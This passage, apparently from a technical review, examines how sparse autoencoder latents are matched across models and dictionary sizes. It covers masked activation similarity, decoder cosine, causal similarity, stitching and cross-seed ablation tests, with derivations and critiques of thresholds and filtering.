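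Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 pairs for emotion words had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 pairs for words about time had a score of 0.59. Shuffling the pairings gave 0.15 for the emotion words and 0.05 for the time words. Small groups are easier to fit by chance, so scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. Between the two Gemma models they compared this way, the 21 pairs for countries scored 0.39, not significantly above the shuffled average of 0.17.

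### Whether filtering inflates the result

Before the second step, Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which either latent was most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest examples had no word in common. They also removed latents that shared a partner. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs.

The filters can greatly change the SVCCA score. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing shared partners raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs for a one-layer model of simple stories, removing latents for full stops and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect. The filters don't use the decoder directions, so they don't directly select for a similar arrangement. But Lan and colleagues had noticed that the punctuation pairs lowered the scores, so the results influenced the choice of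 filter.

Comparing against random pairings is only a partial check. It shows that how well the remaining directions line up depends on how they are paired, but it doesn't test the roughly 80 per cent of pairs that the filters removed. Even a weak correspondence can also produce a very small p-value.

The small story model allows a better check because both SAEs describe the same space. When Lan and colleagues paired the latents by decoder cosine instead, the average cosine was 0.9 and every latent had its own partner. The directions therefore had counterparts, and the lower score before filtering came largely from faulty pairing by activation. This check is not possible between different models, so a latent that the filters remove may have the wrong partner or no counterpart.

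A stricter control is to run the entire procedure on an unrelated dictionary. Lan and colleagues came close to this by training SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. Heap and co-workers had already found that SAEs for random models learn interpretable latents, mostly for single tokens. When Lan and colleagues compared the random model's SAEs with those of the trained model, only 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters, and the scores were very low. This suggests that shared text is not enough to produce the similarity.

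This is good evidence that the method detects something the models have learned, but the SAEs in this test were weak. They were trained on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. Comparisons between SAEs with this shorter training kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs, even when the models were fully trained. Two of these SAEs, trained on the same layer of the same model with different seeds, had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376. A low score can therefore result from poor SAEs rather than from differences between the models.

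The same control would be useful for the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, where the highest correlations belong to single-token latents. Even a model with random weights can produce such latents. Unlike a random SAE, an SAE trained on a Mamba model with random weights would show how much of the 0.681 comes from the text alone.

I think filtering makes Lan and colleagues' scores too high to describe whole dictionaries, but they are reasonable for the minority of latents that can be paired with some confidence.

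### Tokens, texts and tokenizers

Matching the latents of Pythia and Mamba by activation required computing about 174 billion correlations, each over a million tokens. Keeping running totals of the activations, their squares and their products avoids storing every activation, but both models still have to process all the text.

Rare latents need a large sample because only the tokens on which they are active give much information about them. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 100 times in Wang and colleagues' million tokens. In the 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models, it would be active about twice, with roughly a one in ten chance of never being active. With so few active tokens, accidental matches are likely. If two latents are each active only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever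 else they respond to. Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens instead of 30,000 and got broadly similar scores, but the overall scores could be similar even if some individual pairs were wrong.

The measured similarity also depends on the choice of text. Two latents that differ only in how they respond to French will look identical on English text. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with code from GitHub instead of general text, the average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba rose from 0.681 to 0.745. Lan and colleagues found only small differences between two collections of mostly web text.

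Both groups used models that share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. With different tokenizers, the activation lists no longer line up. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", while another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which translates between the internal states of different models, matches each token to the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. This pairs "un" with "unbeliev", even though the second model has by then read six more letters. Exact matches made up about 93 per cent of tokens between Qwen and Llama models but only 23 to 24 per cent between Gemma models and others, and translation failed for every Gemma pairing.

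*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) aligns stretches of text instead of single tokens, and *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to four models. The procedure keeps lengthening the shortest stretch until all of them contain the same text, then takes the activations at the last token of each. In the example, each model contributes one value for the whole of "unbelievable". This avoids comparing models that have processed different amounts of a word, but it discards the tokens in between.

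Ognev and colleagues used this alignment to match separately trained SAEs from four models with about a billion parameters each. Their main interest was a single dictionary trained on all four models, whose latents had a median correlation of 0.785 between models. This was 1.8 times the figure for the separate SAEs, which implies that the separate SAEs scored about 0.44. Tokenizers are one possible reason that this is well below the 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba. Other possible reasons are that Ognev and colleagues used a different SAE design and one layer per model, whereas Wang and colleagues could choose the best partner from any layer.

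## Similarity of activations on shared tokens only

The activation similarity between a latent for the digits in base64 text and a latent for base64 text in general is well below 1, because the general latent is also active on the letters. Similarity over all tokens is therefore a poor way to trace how latents split. Bricken and colleagues instead used masked activation similarity, which compares two latents only on the tokens where one of them is active.

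Let $u$ and $v$ be the two latents' activation lists. The calculation starts by keeping only the tokens where $u$ is active and taking the uncentred cosine over them:

$$c_u = \frac{\sum_{t:\,u_t>0} u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,u_t>0} u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,u_t>0} v_t^2}}$$

It then does the same for the tokens where $v$ is active, which gives $c_v$, and keeps the larger value:

$$M(u, v) = \max(c_u, c_v)$$

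In the ten-token example from the previous section, $u$ is active on tokens 2, 5 and 7 with strengths 2, 6 and 3. On the same tokens, $v$ has strengths 3, 6 and 0, which gives a cosine of 0.89. Over the tokens where $v$ is active (2, 5 and 9), the cosine is 0.95. The masked similarity is the larger of the two values, 0.95, compared with 0.86 over all ten tokens.

Each mask includes every token where one latent is active, even if the other is inactive there, so token 7, where only $u$ is active, lowers $c_u$. Keeping only tokens 2 and 5, where both are active, would raise the cosine to 0.99.

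Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the measure masked cosine similarity (MCS). Maximum cosine similarity, which compares decoder directions, has the same abbreviation.

### The technical-writing graph

Bricken and colleagues found three latents for tokens in technical writing in their smallest dictionary, which had 512 latents. They used masked similarity to follow these three into larger dictionaries for the same model, drawing a link between two latents when their similarity exceeded about 0.4.

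One of the three latents was most active on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of general terms such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The dictionary of 16,384 latents had narrower versions, each raising the probability of terms from its own field: machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup"), and gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime"). The larger dictionaries also distinguished "the" from "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. The links between latents did not form a tree, because latents also merged.

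The predicted words are some independent evidence for these links, because they depend on the decoder directions, while masked similarity uses only the activations. But a few chosen examples are not enough to estimate how many of the graph's links are spurious.

Bricken and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of splitting. It has not been tested as a boundary between matching and non-matching latents, so there is little reason to use it in a study that counts matches.

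Bricken and colleagues also left out the "ultralow density cluster", a group of latents that activate extremely rarely. In one of their dictionaries, the latents formed two main groups, one active on roughly one token in 10 million and the other on roughly one in 100,000. Almost none of the latents in the rarer group had a clear meaning, while almost all of those in the other group did. They think the rarer group is probably an artifact of SAE training, and found that longer training eliminates more of it. In large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups can overlap in frequency, but the latents' biases and the dot products of their encoder and decoder directions still separate them.

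Masked similarity would have been unreliable for these latents anyway, because each would be active on only about one token even in a sample of 10 million.

### Containment, not identity

The effect of the mask follows from the definition. The results in this sub-section are derivations, not measurements on trained SAEs.

Because $u$ is zero outside its own tokens, dropping all other tokens changes neither the sum of products nor the length of $u$. Only the length of $v$ shrinks. If $c$ is the cosine over all tokens and $e_v$ is the share of $v$'s squared activation that falls on $u$'s tokens, then

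$$c_u = \frac{c}{\sqrt{e_v}}, \qquad e_v = \frac{\sum_{t:\,u_t>0} v_t^2}{\sum_t v_t^2}$$

The same argument gives $c_v = c/\sqrt{e_u}$, where $e_u$ is the share of $u$'s squared activation on $v$'s tokens. Keeping the larger value means dividing by the square root of the smaller share:

$$M(u, v) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\min(e_u, e_v)}}$$

Each share is at most 1, so the masked score is at least as high as the unmasked one. Masking raises the score most when one latent has most of its activation on tokens where the other is inactive.

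Suppose a parent latent in a small dictionary is active on 100 tokens with strength 1, and a child latent in a larger dictionary is active on four of those tokens with the same strength. Their activation vectors have a dot product of 4 and norms of 10 and 2, so the unmasked cosine is 4/20, or 0.2. The child's four tokens account for 4 per cent of the parent's squared activation, so dividing 0.2 by $\sqrt{0.04}$ gives a masked score of 1.

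The size of the child makes no difference to this result. Suvorikova and colleagues model a split in which each child copies its parent's activation on some of the parent's tokens. The unmasked cosine is then the square root of the child's share of the parent's squared activation. Masking removes exactly this factor, so every child scores 1. (They handle splitting differently themselves, by dividing each latent's weight among several partners.)

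Absorption also produces scores of 1. Take a dictionary A with separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", and a dictionary B whose "short" latent has absorbed the more general feature. Suppose that "short" accounts for 4 per cent of the squared activation of A's "starts with S" latent, and that A's two latents have proportional strengths on that word, as Suvorikova and colleagues assume in their model of absorption. The scores are then:

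| Latent in A | Latent in B | Unmasked cosine | Masked similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | "starts with S", inactive on "short" | 0.98 | 1 |
| "starts with S" | "short" | 0.2 | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S", inactive on "short" | 0 | 0 |
| "short" | "short" | 1 | 1 |

The unmasked cosine identifies the better partner for A's "starts with S" latent, but the masked score is 1 for two candidates. The masked score also doesn't reveal the absorption, because a "short" latent that had absorbed nothing would still score 1 with A's "starts with S" latent.

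Absorption has the opposite effect within a single dictionary. A's two latents score 1 with each other because "short" starts with S, while B's two score 0 because they are never active together. A search for general and specific latents within B would therefore miss this pair.

Masked similarity therefore measures containment: how far the tokens of one latent lie inside those of the other. This is clearest when both latents have constant strength. If they are active on $a$ and $b$ tokens and share $o$ of them, then

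$$M = \sqrt{\frac{o}{\min(a, b)}}$$

A score of 0.4 then means that the latents share only 16 per cent of the rarer one's tokens. If the strengths instead vary, are unrelated to each other, and have a standard deviation equal to their mean for each latent when it is active, the score is about half as large, and reaching 0.4 takes an overlap of 64 per cent. Latents that share all of the rarer one's tokens still score 0.5, so two latents can be linked at a threshold of 0.4 even if there is no relation between how strongly each activates on the shared tokens.

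### Spurious matches

Containment is weak evidence when one latent is active almost everywhere. Consider a latent with the same strength on every token. If a sparse latent's active values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine over its tokens is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The score is 0.71 when the standard deviation of the sparse latent's activations on the shared tokens equals their mean, whatever that latent responds to. It falls below 0.4 only when the standard deviation is more than 2.3 times the mean, so the constant latent would be linked to most latents in a typical dictionary.

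A latent can cause this problem without being active on every token. If it is active on a random fraction $p$ of tokens, and both latents have constant strength, the expected score is about $\sqrt{p}$. At 20 per cent of tokens this is 0.45, which is above the threshold. This chance level depends only on how often the more common latent is active.

Cao and colleagues describe a real latent of this density. It is active on 20 per cent of their test tokens, has no clear token-level meaning, and has a decoder direction close to the one along which the model's activation vectors vary most. They measure activation coverage, the fraction of a child latent's active tokens on which the parent is also active. If activation strengths are constant, this equals the square of the masked cosine over the child's tokens. The dense latent perfectly covered most of the interpretable, sparser child latents they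 considered.

A parent's activation can also be too weak to matter. Another of their latents is mainly active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, it has two children with more specialised uses of the same theme and a third that is active on "Republican" and "Democrat", although the parent is only weakly active on those political words.

Cosine similarity does not depend on scale, so the masked score does not reflect how weakly a latent is active on the shared tokens. Suppose a parent latent has strength 10 on 96 tokens and 0.1 on four others, and a second latent is active only on those four, at strength 5. The unmasked cosine is 0.002, but the masked cosine is 1 because both latents have constant strength over the four shared tokens.

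Both of Cao and colleagues' examples come from their own SAE design, in which a latent with an assigned parent can activate only when that parent is active. This gives every assigned pair perfect coverage, whatever the two latents mean, so these examples may overstate how often the problem arises in ordinary SAEs. However, Cao and colleagues also report spurious pairs in other designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

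Very rare latents cause a different kind of error. If a latent is active on only one token in the sample, its cosine with any latent of the other dictionary that is active on that token compares two single positive numbers, so it is always 1. The 768-latent SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small has about 35 active latents per token on average, so about 35 of its latents would tie as the best match for a latent seen once.

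Bussmann and Leask were less worried about the difference between measures. They found that, for similar latents, masked similarity correlated highly with decoder cosine, which takes less computation. (Besides the sum of products, masked similarity needs two more running totals for every pair of latents.) In their later work with colleagues, the coefficient of determination between activation similarity and decoder cosine was 0.87 for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. That paper describes the activation measure as a cosine and doesn't mention a mask. With or without a mask, the comparison covers only pairs that already have similar directions. It is good evidence that decoder cosine works for those pairs, but it leaves out unrelated latents that merely share tokens, for which masked similarity is misleading.

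### Checking a high score

The simplest improvement is to report $c_u$ and $c_v$ separately instead of keeping only the larger. If both are high, the latents are active on mostly the same tokens. If one is high and the other low, one latent's tokens lie mostly inside the other's, and the low value shows which latent is broader.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small using two fractions of tokens instead of cosines. Sufficiency is how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is. Two latents in the first layer, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life", each had a sufficiency of at least 0.999 for a latent for "Life" in the next layer.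 A latent for Estonia was almost never active without two earlier latents, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for place names. All four links would look strong under a single masked score, which would not distinguish a later latent that combines several narrower ones from one that narrows down broader ones.

Separate scores are still not enough to tell a real child from a coincidence. The values below come from the constructed examples above, with two added details. The sparse latent in the second row is active on one token in 1,000, and the broad latent in the last row is active on 100 tokens at equal strength.

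| Broad latent and narrow latent | Over the broad latent's tokens | Over the narrow latent's tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and real child | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Constant latent and any sparse latent | 0.02 | 0.71 | All of the sparse latent's tokens |
| Parent and unrelated latent, weak overlap | 0.002 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad latent and a latent active once | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of shared tokens should appear beside every score. Balcells and colleagues warn that a similarity based on fewer than about ten may be spurious, though excluding such scores would remove even the real child in the table. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96 per cent of all pairs had ten or fewer shared tokens in a sample of 2 million, and 86 per cent still did in a sample of 10 million. Balcells and colleagues chose 10 million because using 100 million changed the Pearson correlations by only 0.00019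 on average. But most of those correlations were close to zero in both samples, so the small average is weak evidence that 10 million is enough for the rare latents that need the extra text most.

Requiring each latent to be active on a minimum number of tokens removes the worst cases before matching. A latent active on one token in 100,000 needs a sample of about a million tokens to reach ten active ones. Ultralow density latents would need about 100 million.

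The number of shared tokens needed to make an accidental match unlikely depends on how often the broader latent is active. A latent active on a random 1 per cent of tokens has a 1 in 100 million chance of being active on all of four given tokens. For a latent active on 20 per cent of tokens, the chance is 1 in 625, and ten tokens are needed to reduce it to about 1 in 10 million. When a search covers thousands of candidates, the chance of finding at least one accidental match is higher.

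One can measure this chance level by shuffling one dictionary's activations relative to the text, recomputing the masked scores, and keeping each latent's best score, as in the real search. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each latent activates but removes any connection to the other dictionary. It reveals the constant latent, because that latent's scores do not change.

However, shuffling tokens one by one makes the chance level too low. A latent is often active many times in one document, so ten shared tokens from the same page are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Sliding all of a dictionary's activations along the text by the same random distance keeps these repeated activations together. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise treat documents, not tokens, as the independent units when they calculate the uncertainty of their comparisons.

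Weak overlaps need a separate check because the time latent's low activations on political words may recur too regularly to be chance. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active only when it reaches 20 per cent of its own maximum. Maximum activations vary so widely that a fixed cut-off might exclude all of one latent's activations and almost none of another's. In the constructed example, the parent reaches only 1 per cent of its maximum on the four shared tokens, so they no longer count as overlap. However, a single extreme value can raise the relative cut-off enough to exclude a latent's ordinary activity.

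Cao and colleagues add a check on direction. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the tokens where the child is active from all others, and treat its weight vector $d^*$ as the direction of the child's concept. A parent $p$ and child $c$ receive the score

$$S(p, c) = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

so both decoder directions must point partly along $d^*$. This score was much lower for the time latent and its political child than for the two genuine children. The dense latent also had little similarity to the concept directions of the ten latents it covered best. The check requires all the directions to lie in one space, which rules it out for dictionaries from different models.

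## When direction, activation and effect disagree

The best evidence that decoder cosine can stand in for activation similarity comes from Leask and colleagues, who reported an R² of 0.87 between the two for latent pairs with cosines above 0.5 in two GPT-2 Small dictionaries. Their activation score was most likely the masked one that Bussmann and Leask used in an earlier post on the same dictionaries. That score measures containment, so the result supports the fairly narrow claim that, among latents with similar directions, closer directions go with fuller containment.

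### What exact reconstruction allows

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation vector exactly. Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. They measure activation similarity as the uncentred cosine between two latents' activations over all inputs.

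For the case of identical directions, suppose every activation vector lies along one direction $g$, with varying strength. Two latents both add $g$, but one is active only at strengths up to 2 and the other only above 2:

| Strength of the activation vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the low-strength latent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of the high-strength latent | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

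The reconstruction is exact on every token. The decoder cosine is 1, and the activation similarity is 0 because the latents are never active together.

An ordinary ReLU encoder could not compute the low-strength latent, whose activation rises with strength and then drops to zero. But it can produce the same disagreement if the activation vector also carries some information about context. Let the vectors be $(z, 5)$ in one context and $(z, -5)$ in another, with $z$ between 0 and 10. Two latents with the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ can have the activations

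$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 5) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 5)$$

At $(3, 5)$ the two latents' activations are 3 and 0, and at $(3, -5)$ they are 0 and 3. Two other latents can reconstruct the second coordinate. The activations of the first two sum to $z$, which is also the activation a single latent for $(1, 0)$ would have, so the sparsity penalty does not discourage the split. The encoder directions of the first two, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, are perpendicular, so comparing encoders would reveal the difference.

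In the reverse case, two features always occur together. Suppose the activation vectors are $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$, and two latents have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both latents have activations 1, 2 and 3, so their activation similarity is 1, while their decoder cosine is 0. The sparsity penalty matters here because, as in absorption, it favours merging the two latents into one with direction $(1, 1)$.

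The proof and the 0.87 are compatible because the proof concerns what SAEs can represent, while the 0.87 describes what training produced in one pair of dictionaries. The perpendicular latents also fall outside the range that the 0.87 covers. Latents that share a direction but activate on different tokens fall inside that range. Even the masked score would be 0 for them, so the close relation is good evidence that they are uncommon in these two dictionaries. They may be more common in other dictionaries, given the gaps between decoder and encoder cosines in Zhang and Wang's survey.

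### How later layers reshape the angle

Neither measure shows directly what a latent does to the model's output. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $x$ into an output, such as the logits, the scores that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. Removing latent $i$ changes the output by

$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x)$$

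Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents as the cosine between these changes, taken over all inputs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2}}$$

For a small enough removal, one can replace $F$ by its slope. The change is then approximately $-f_i(x)\,J d_i$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each output responds to each coordinate of $x$. If $J$ is the same for every input, the activations and directions separate:

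$$s_{ij} \approx \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the activation similarity. The second factor is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have stretched, shrunk or rotated them.

For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a decoder cosine of 0.6. Later layers that double the second coordinate reduce the cosine to 0.35, and layers that halve it raise the cosine to 0.83. With an activation similarity of 0.9, the causal similarity is 0.32 when the coordinate is doubled and 0.75 when it is halved.

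Activation similarity therefore sets an upper limit on causal similarity in this approximation. Two latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, even if they add the same direction. Decoder cosine sets no such limit, because perpendicular directions can have the same effect. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ do if the later layers respond only to the sum of the two coordinates. When $J$ varies from input to input, the limit becomes an activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs where the output responds strongly to the two directions.

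Nearly parallel directions can even have opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues take two perpendicular unit vectors, $u$ and $v$, and build the decoder directions

$$d_i = \frac{u + \epsilon v}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}, \qquad d_j = \frac{u - \epsilon v}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}$$

If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the directions $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers respond to $v$ but not to $u$, only the components $+\epsilon v$ and $-\epsilon v$ affect the output. These point in opposite directions, so the reshaped cosine is −1 and the causal similarity is the activation similarity with its sign reversed.

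Later layers can ignore a direction completely. In GPT-2, every layer and the final readout read the residual stream through a normalisation step that subtracts the average of its coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate changes nothing. But the effects can oppose each other even when later layers respond to $u$. If the responses to $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, this happens when the response to $v$ is more than $1/\epsilon$ times as strong as the response to $u$. The required factor is 10 for a decoder cosine of 0.98, but only about 2.4 for a cosine of 0.7. A very high cosine is therefore much better protection against opposite effects than one that just passes the conventional threshold.

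These results assume a small change, but removing a latent completely can be a large one. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error using the curvature of $F$ along the whole path from the original activation vector to the ablated one, because the curvature at the starting point is not enough. For example, $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ has slope 1 and curvature 0 at $z = 0$, so the approximation predicts that removing a contribution of 1 from there changes $F$ by −1. The actual change is $-1 - K$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large.

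### The PLOS citation latents

In the two one-layer language models of Bricken and colleagues, latent 3949 in one dictionary and latent 3321 in the other have an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Logit weights are the amounts by which a latent raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. Both latents are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and occasionally on the abbreviations of two other PLOS journals.

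The useful effect of both latents is to predict the full stop after the abbreviation, which is the only token with a high weight in both models. Bricken and colleagues attribute the other weights to interference, and suggest that a latent's effect on a token may not matter if other parts of the model have already made that token implausible.

A correlation over the whole vocabulary can hide agreement on one token. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, the full stop has a weight of 5 in both latents, and the other weights scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The full stop contributes about 1 per cent of each latent's total squared weight. If the other weights have a correlation of −0.05, the overall correlation is about −0.04.

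The measures also disagree for less extreme pairs. The two latents for Arabic script have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23. Both raise the scores of Arabic tokens, while their many smaller weights look like noise. If we treat these correlations as cosines and ignore the final normalisation, the factorization gives a causal similarity of only about 0.21, even though the two latents appear to have the same function.

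The score is low partly because it is measured on logits. Changing the logit of an implausible token barely changes any probability, so comparing probabilities instead would give most of the interference little weight. Causal similarity depends on which output one compares, so it is not a single standard for checking the other measures.

Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure closer to the effect on actual predictions, but ablating every latent on every token would have taken too much computation. They instead multiplied a latent's activation on each token by its logit weight for the token that came next in the text. The attribution similarity of two latents is the correlation between their lists of these products. It agreed closely with activation similarity, so they concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models. Some of this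 agreement is automatic, because both scores are close to zero for sparse latents that are never active together. The result also may not carry over to deeper models, where many layers can change a latent's contribution before it reaches the output.

### Adding latents to a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested decoder cosine against a different kind of effect, the change in an SAE's reconstruction error when it gains a latent from another SAE. They call the method stitching. They took each of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionary in turn, added its contribution to the reconstruction of the 768-latent SAE, and measured the change in squared error. Bussmann and Leask give the full counts:

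| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Of the 657 latents at or below 0.7, 96 per cent lowered the error. They contribute information that the smaller SAE lacks, and Leask and colleagues call them novel latents. Of the 879 above 0.7, 68 per cent raised the error. Bussmann and Leask explain that the smaller SAE already represents most of the information in these latents, so adding them duplicates it.

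A simple calculation shows why the change comes near 0.7. Suppose an activation vector consists of one feature with direction $d$ and strength $s$, and the smaller SAE has a single relevant latent with direction $b$. If $c$ is the cosine between $d$ and $b$, the best reconstruction is $sc\,b$. Adding a latent that contributes $s\,d$ changes the squared error by

$$\lVert s\,d - sc\,b - s\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert s\,d - sc\,b\rVert^2 = s^2(2c^2 - 1)$$

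The error falls when $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ and rises when $c$ is above it. In this case, the latent stops reducing the error at exactly 45 degrees, the angle that Bussmann and Leask mention as a rough justification for their threshold.

The crossover is lower when several existing latents together represent the new latent's direction. With three mutually perpendicular latents, each having a cosine of $c$ with the new one, the crossover is $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$. This may explain why Leask and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A maximum cosine measures only the closest single match and misses what several weaker matches represent together.

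The 0.7 threshold correctly predicts whether a latent will raise or lower the error for 80 per cent of the GPT-2 latents, compared with 59 per cent for always predicting a fall. Almost all of its mistakes are latents with a cosine above 0.7 that still lower the error. A low cosine is therefore good evidence that the smaller SAE is missing something, but a high cosine is weaker evidence that it is missing nothing.

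Adding all 657 novel latents together reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent, about half the gap between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues then linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group in the smaller SAE for its counterpart from the larger one. Most swaps raised the error when made alone, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. When made in sequence after the novel latents were added, the swaps lowered the error on average. By repeating both steps, the researchers moved from an SAE with 768 latents through intermediate sizes to one with 12,288.

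Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from many dictionary sizes. Without retraining the decoder, performance began to fall as they added more sizes, because latents with cosines just below 0.7 still overlap and their shared components add up. After retraining, a combined SAE with 40,214 latents reconstructed better than the original with 98,304, but this was partly because many more of its latents were active at once, so the two aren't directly comparable.

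Stitching tests whether a dictionary already contains some information. It doesn't test whether two latents do the same thing, because a latent can be redundant without having a single counterpart if several others together cover the same information. The experiment also measures error at the SAE's layer rather than the effect on the model's output.

### Removing a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effect on the output directly in two vision encoders, which turn an image into a set of vectors, one per patch. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP on images paired with text. Because these models use image patches instead of text tokens, the pass rates below may not apply to language models, although the algebra does.

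Li used three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary width, training five SAEs with different seeds for each. From each SAE, Li sampled 128 latents and paired each with its one-to-one match by decoder cosine in the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed a latent from every patch of an image, ran the later layers, and recorded the change in the encoder's output. If $\delta$ is this change and $\delta'$ is the change from removing the match instead, the output error is

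$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much scores exactly 0.25.

This is stricter than causal similarity because the sizes of the effects must agree too. If $R$ is the ratio of their sizes and $s$ is their causal similarity, then $\varepsilon = 1 + R^2 - 2Rs$. The lowest possible error for a given $s$ is $1 - s^2$, so a pair needs a causal similarity of at least 0.87 to pass.

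| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Li chose the bound of 0.25, but that choice does not explain the differences between settings. With a bound of 0.5, the pass rates for the two DINOv2 settings still differ, at 16 and 75 per cent. Dictionary width matters more than the bound. At layer 11 of DINOv2, SAEs with 6,144 latents had a pass rate of 41 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for SAEs half as wide. The layer 6 SAEs have by far the most active latents and also the most model layers after them, so it is unclear which causes their low pass rate.

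In all three settings, every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. Of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 41 per cent still failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 21 per cent in SigLIP and 11 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2.

Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried replacing the single match with up to eight latents from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all its latents. The weighted sum raised the number of passes only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. In each setting, at most 11 pairs with either cosine at 0.7 or below passed this way.

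The controls almost never passed. Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random while the encoders learned, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. In two of the settings, Li also matched latents to SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. These results confirm that the test is not too lenient, but these controls are easy to reject because unrelated effects have a causal similarity near zero and therefore an error of at least about 1, four times the limit.

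In another check, more relevant to matching by angle, Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder rows to different latents while leaving every decoder direction in place. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed. This is a practical version of the case in the proof where the directions are identical but the activations differ.

### Predicting the result without running the model

Running the later layers for every pair takes a lot of compute, so Li tried two rules that need less. The cosine rule uses only the SAE weights and predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on a separate set of pairs, and the best decoder threshold was much higher than the conventional 0.7.

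The layer rule compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAEs sit. Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be their activations on a patch. Because decoder directions have length one, the squared difference between their contributions is

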